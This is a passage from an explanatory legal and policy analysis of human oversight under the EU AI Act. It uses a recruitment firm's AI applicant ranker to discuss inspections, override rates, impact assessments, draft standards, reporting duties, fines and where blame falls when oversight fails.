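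A milder limit could still help. The firm could let each person apply for three vacancies a week, or close a vacancy after 200 applications. Closing a vacancy early favours people who can apply within the hour, including those whose AI agents apply for them, so a lottery among everyone who applies in the first week would be fairer. Both methods turn away good applicants before anyone reads their applications. But those applicants at least know that nobody has assessed them, while someone who is ranked 900th and rejected automatically may think a recruiter read their application and judged it too weak.

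## How can an authority check oversight, and who answers when it fails?

Suppose an inspector from the market surveillance authority visits the recruitment firm in 2028. The firm shows her a rota, four training certificates and a task description that lets overseers override the ranker. These documents show that the firm assigned and trained people, but not that any of the four would find the forklift licence on page two. Bauer argues that this is true of the AI Act in general, because an outsider can observe procedure, but procedure is a poor guide to whether a person can catch and reverse a bad output.

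### Checking papers and testing people

Langer and colleagues expect inspections to fall somewhere between completing a checklist and testing overseers at work. A checklist can grow indefinitely, because an item such as "the overseer has had adequate training" leads to further items on skills, shift lengths and job design. It is also unclear how often an authority should repeat the check, or whether signs of a problem should trigger a new one. If the authority inspects only after something has gone wrong, the firm can present whatever it did as the best possible arrangement.

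A performance test needs right answers to compare the overseer's decisions with, and for fairness there may not be any. Langer and colleagues note that fairness has several definitions that cannot all hold at once. Suppose 30% of the men who apply for a warehouse job have a forklift licence, and 20% of the women. An overseer who moves up a woman without a licence has corrected an error if fairness means inviting equal shares of men and women, but has introduced one if it means treating equally qualified people alike. An inspector would do better to plant errors that nobody disputes, such as a missed licence, but a good result would then be little evidence that the overseers prevent discrimination.

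The test also has to be large. If the inspector plants ten errors and an overseer corrects seven, her detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. With 100 planted errors and 70 corrections, the range narrows to 60% to 79%. The inspector also needs to include correct ranks, to see how many the overseer wrongly changes. Even if she changes none of 100 correct ranks, her false override rate could still be about 3%. At ten minutes each, those 200 cases would take one overseer about 33 hours. Four overseers could manage them over a month at two or three cases a day each, but the result would then describe the team and not any one person. It may also be out of date after the next software update or change of staff.

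Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, with a performance test when the checklist gives no clear result. They leave open how to do this, and call for standards that draw on psychology and for research into what oversight duties achieve in practice. Their condition for testing seems too weak, because certificates are easy to obtain and a firm with token oversight can clearly pass the checklist. Complaints from applicants, or an implausibly short time per case, would be better reasons to test.

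Time per case is the easiest of these to check, since the inspector only has to divide the overseers' working hours by the number of decisions. An average of 1.2 seconds, as alleged against Cigna, almost certainly means that nobody reviewed the cases individually, but an average of ten minutes doesn't prove that anyone read the whole file.

The ranker's logs may not give the inspector enough evidence. Article 26(6) requires the firm to keep only logs that the system generates automatically and that the firm controls. If the software company hosts the ranker, the inspector may have to ask that company for them. The logs also may not name the people who verified a result, because the Act expressly requires this only for remote biometric identification. The firm's own records of individual checks, which it already needs as evidence under the GDPR, would help supply the missing information.

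Article 26 obliges deployers to cooperate with the authorities, according to the text in Eduverse, but it does not mention planted errors. EU market surveillance law lets authorities obtain product samples under a cover identity. Sending invented applicants through the ranker would be similar, though a firm might dispute whether the law allows it.

If the firm uses a second AI system to choose which applications people see, the inspector can check that system too. Bauer cites a study that sorted 58 AI models into families with 94% accuracy from how they respond to small random changes in their input. A firm that claims its filter is independent of the ranker might have to show that the two don't rest on the same underlying model. In another study Bauer cites, when two language models both got a question wrong on one benchmark, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

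### What an override rate can't prove

An inspector may be tempted to look only at how many ranks the overseers change, since the firm probably has that figure already. But one figure can't reveal three unknowns, namely how often the ranker is wrong, how many of its errors people correct, and how many correct ranks they spoil. The five firms below show only two different override rates between them:

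| Firm | Ranks that are wrong | Detection rate | False override rate | Ranks changed | Wrong ranks left per 1,000 examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful overseers, good ranker | 5% | 80% | 0% | 4% | 10 |
| Overseers who change ranks at random | 5% | 4% | 4% | 4% | 86 |
| Inattentive overseers, poor ranker | 40% | 10% | 0% | 4% | 360 |
| Careful overseers, poor ranker | 25% | 80% | 0% | 20% | 50 |
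| Overseers who distrust a good ranker | 5% | 80% | 17% | 20% | about 170 |

The best and the worst of these firms both change 4% of ranks. A rate of 20% could result from overseers correcting a bad ranker or making a good one worse.

An inspector can learn more from a change in the override rate than from a single figure. If the rate falls from 8% to 1% in a month and the software hasn't changed, something has probably changed for the overseers, such as a new target. The inspector would still have to ask them what happened.

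### What some deployers must declare in advance

Article 27 requires certain deployers to describe their oversight in a fundamental rights impact assessment before they first use a system. The duty covers public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and deployers that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. Systems for critical infrastructure are exempt. The recruitment firm normally falls outside the duty, but it might be covered if a city paid it to find work for unemployed residents.

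The assessment must describe how the deployer implements human oversight "according to the instructions for use". It must also identify who could be harmed, what the deployer will do if harm occurs, and how people can complain. The deployer sends the results to the market surveillance authority and updates the assessment when something in it changes. If its data protection impact assessment already covers a point, the deployer can refer to that instead of repeating it.

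On 16 November 2026 the European Commission published a draft of the questionnaire that deployers will have to use for fundamental rights impact assessments (*Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*). Its AI Office wrote the draft with input from the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights. The questions follow the order of Article 27(1), and an explanatory notice covers who must do an assessment, when, and how this duty relates to the provider's. Comments are open until 15 January 2027. The AI Office also invited deployers to try the draft on one of their own systems, and it plans to turn the final version into an online tool.

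A description written before first use can give an authority a plan to check, but not evidence that the oversight works. If a bank declares that 12 people will oversee 4,000 credit decisions a day and examine every refusal, the authority can work out the time per case without a site visit. The authority can't do that if the bank writes only that "trained staff monitor the system". The final template should therefore have fields for the number of overseers, the expected number of outputs, the share that people will examine and the minutes per review. The Act's wording is broad enough to allow this.

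### A standard written mainly for providers

A European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is now in draft. *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a catalogue entry from Germany's standards body, DIN, lists the draft as published on 7 August and open for public comment until 7 October. An older project page from the Institute for Standardization of Serbia shows that Part 1 of the series was originally going to cover oversight together with logging and transparency.

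According to DIN, the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is not specific to any sector. Its main audience is organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. The software company fits that description much better than the recruitment firm does, and a standard for every sector is unlikely to specify how long a recruiter needs to review an application.

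The legal benefit also goes to the provider. The European Parliament explains that the Act presumes a system complies if it conforms to a harmonised standard published in the Official Journal. For high-risk systems, this presumption covers the design requirements, including Article 14, but not the deployer's duties in Article 26. A ranker could therefore meet the standard even if the firm using it gave its overseers 72 seconds per application.

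The development of these standards has also drawn criticism. In the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), published on 27 November, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho raised concerns with the Commission about the organisations that write them. Access is also a problem because DIN sells the oversight draft from €105.20. That is a small sum for a software company, but an overseer who wants to know what the standard requires of her workplace is unlikely to pay it.

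### When the firm must stop and report

Inspectors can visit few firms, so the Act also relies on deployers to report problems. Under Article 26(5), the firm must report the problem "without undue delay" and suspend the ranker once it has reason to consider that using the ranker as instructed may put health, safety or fundamental rights at risk.

One misread licence probably doesn't meet this threshold, because the Act takes its idea of risk from product safety law, where the danger must exceed what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's purpose. A ranker that puts nearly every Greek CV near the bottom probably meets it.

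If a serious incident occurs, the firm must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include deaths and serious injuries, but also breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, so unlawful discrimination by the ranker could qualify even if nobody is hurt. If the firm can't reach the provider, it takes over the provider's reporting duty under Article 73, which normally sets a limit of 15 days. Banks can meet the monitoring duty through their existing governance rules, and the police need not hand over sensitive operational data.

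The Article places these duties on the firm and doesn't mention the overseer, although she is most likely to notice the problem. Pressing her stop button is separate from the firm's duty to suspend use. She can halt the ranker for an afternoon because something looks odd, and the firm then has to decide whether it has reason to suspend use and inform the authority.

It is less clear when the firm "has reason to consider" that there is a risk. If an overseer tells her manager about the Greek CVs on Monday and the manager does nothing until Friday, the firm can hardly argue that it knew nothing before Friday. If she noticed the pattern and told nobody, it is harder to say when the firm had reason to consider the risk. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, notes in its overview that draft Commission guidance deals with a similar question, when a provider becomes aware of a serious incident.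 The firm can avoid most of the difficulty by naming one person for overseers to tell and setting a deadline for that person to decide.

The duty to suspend has a gap because it applies when use "in accordance with the instructions" may create the risk. If the ranker is safe when people check it as instructed, and the danger arises because the firm doesn't give them time to do so, a literal reading doesn't require the firm to suspend anything. The firm would still breach its other duties, but it has no express obligation to report itself for having too few overseers.

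In that situation an overseer can go to the authority on her own. Article 87 of the Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to people who report infringements of the Act. If her employer dismisses her after such a report, the employer has to prove it had another reason. This protection is stronger than any in Article 26, but it applies only to reporting a breach of the law, not to the ordinary work of correcting ranks.

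### Fines fall on the organisation

Article 99 caps the fine for breaching Article 26 at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small and medium-sized companies, whichever is lower). Authorities must consider factors such as how serious the breach was, how many people it affected and how well the firm cooperated. Giving an authority false information, such as an invented rota, carries a separate maximum fine of €7.5 million or 1% of turnover.

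The maximum fine is €60 million for a staffing group with a turnover of €2 billion, and €240,000 for the recruitment firm if its turnover is €8 million. To give every application ten minutes, the firm would need 29 more people, who could cost about €1.45 million a year at €50,000 each. Article 26 probably doesn't require that many. If it did, a firm that considered only fines might risk one rather than hire them, unless it expected the authority to return every few months or stop it from using the ranker.

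If the overseers only rubber-stamp rejections, the firm may also be in breach of Article 22 of the GDPR. The maximum fine is €20 million or 4% of turnover, whichever is higher, with no lower ceiling for small companies. Fines must be proportionate, so the firm would not pay anything near €20 million, but its legal exposure is still greater under the GDPR than under the AI Act.

None of this money goes to the rejected driver. He can seek compensation from the firm under the GDPR for harm caused by unlawful use of his data. A planned AI Liability Directive would have made evidence easier to obtain in such disputes, but Bauer recounts that the Commission dropped it in February 2025. The new Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, eases the burden of proof in technically complex cases. But it covers injuries, damaged property and lost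 data, and claims go mainly against manufacturers. It could help a patient whose insulin pump failed, but it would hardly help a man who lost the chance of an interview.

### What can happen to the overseer

An employee who oversees the ranker isn't a deployer, so she can't be fined under Article 99. A self-employed recruiter who buys the ranker and checks it alone is both deployer and overseer, and would have to pay any fine.

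The employer can warn or dismiss the employee for careless work, within the limits of national employment law. It can sometimes claim money from her, but many countries restrict this. In Germany, an employee who causes damage at work owes nothing for slight negligence, usually a share for ordinary negligence and normally the full amount for gross negligence or intent. The courts weigh the circumstances, which would surely include a workload of 300 applications a day.

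Professional rules matter more in medicine than in recruitment. A radiologist who signs off a scan because the AI found nothing remains responsible for the diagnosis, and may have to answer to a medical board. If a missed tumour harms the patient, a prosecutor may also ask whether a careful radiologist would have seen it. Recruiters seldom hold a professional licence that a regulator could withdraw. They are unlikely to be prosecuted for carelessness, but they can be for deliberate discrimination. French law, for example, punishes discrimination in hiring with up to three years in prison.

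The consequences of failed oversight can fall unevenly, as a case from Arizona shows. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe. The safety driver, whose job was to watch the road and brake if necessary, had been looking at her phone. Uber had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one a few months earlier. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Prosecutors had found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The US National Transportation Safety Board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause, but it also criticised Uber for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention to automation.

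The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this pattern a "moral crumple zone." *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator takes the blame despite having had only limited control over what the system did, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots made fatal mistakes. Public accounts focused on those mistakes much more than on how years of automated flying had left crews with little practice for such a moment.

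The Tempe driver only partly fits the description. She had a working brake and could have watched the road, so some of the blame was fair. But the people who decided to have one person sit alone in the car for hours, watching a system that nearly always worked, faced no comparable consequences.

The recruitment firm's record-keeping could produce the same result. The log has an overseer's name next to the forklift driver's rejection, but not the name of the manager who gave her 300 applications that day. If the firm also records each overseer's daily caseload and any request for more time, an inspector or a court can see who had control over what. An overseer who thinks her workload makes real checks impossible should say so in writing, to protect both herself and the applicants.

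### Do heavy penalties make oversight better or worse?

Bauer's September 2026 paper formally models penalties and human oversight. The penalties are payments promised in contracts, not fines. A company that delivers AI-assisted work, such as a legal opinion or a scan report, says it has people who can step in when the AI fails. Clients can't see whether this is true, but the company can make the claim believable by promising to pay a large sum if the work turns out to be wrong.

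The sum the company promises to pay for an error has to exceed the client's loss, because the client can't always prove the error. If a contract is worth €100,000 and the client could prove 51% of errors, the company has to promise about €196,000, or 1.96 times the value, for the client to break even on average. This works only if the company can pay that much and a court will enforce the promise.

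English courts enforce such a clause unless it is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that courts would accept the upkeep of human backup as such an interest, but only if the clause makes the claim believable. This makes the argument circular, since a clause is believable only if people expect courts to enforce it. In the English version of the model, courts enforce payment of four times the loss if they accept the interest, and of the loss alone if they don't.

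In the model, the market's expectation of what courts will enforce on average rises to four times the loss if it starts above 1.77 times, and falls to the bare loss if it starts below that. If the market expects twice the loss, the clause works in 46% of cases. Courts enforce four times the loss in those cases and the bare loss in the rest, so the average is 2.38 times the loss and expectations rise. If the market expects 1.5 times the loss, the clause works in only about 1% of cases, the average is 1.03 times the loss, and expectations fall. Once they reach the bare loss, no promise can make the claim believable, because proof is never certain.

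In Bauer's model, if insurers withdraw and companies can pay only 1.5 times the value of a contract, expectations start to fall. After three periods they are below the tipping point, and they don't recover when the insurers return. A shorter withdrawal does no lasting damage. For the United States and Austria, the model has no tipping point under its main assumptions, and courts always end up enforcing only the loss.

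A computer check confirmed the core logic of the collapse, but the assumptions are weaker. Bauer acknowledges that no court is known to have accepted human backup as a legitimate interest, and one judgment rejecting it would remove the tipping point. The figure of four comes from a single dispute about default interest on a loan. Other plausible inputs move the tipping point to anywhere between about 1.6 and 2.2. Companies may also be able to avoid this kind of review by wording the promise as a price adjustment. Bauer runs a compliance consultancy, an interest the paper discloses.

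The model also leaves out the overseer's behaviour, so it can't show how heavy a penalty can be before she does her job worse. A simpler calculation gives part of the answer. Suppose an overseer wants only to avoid trouble. If a missed error and a wrong override would cause her equal trouble, she will override when she thinks the chance that a rank is wrong is above 50%. If a missed error would cause her ten times as much trouble, she will override when that chance is above 9%, since 1 ÷ (1 + 10) is about 0.09. If only overrides cause her trouble, as in the Polish employment offices, she will never override.

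Doubling both penalties doesn't change these thresholds. It may make her more careful, or it may make her hide her mistakes or look for another job, and the calculation can't be used to predict which. The relative size of the penalties determines when she overrides, and it should match the harm that each kind of mistake does to applicants and clients. The authority's penalties should match those harms too. If it fined firms only for wrongly rejecting good applicants, the recruitment firm could protect itself by telling its overseers to move up anyone they had doubts about, and its clients would have to interview more people who can't drive a forklift.
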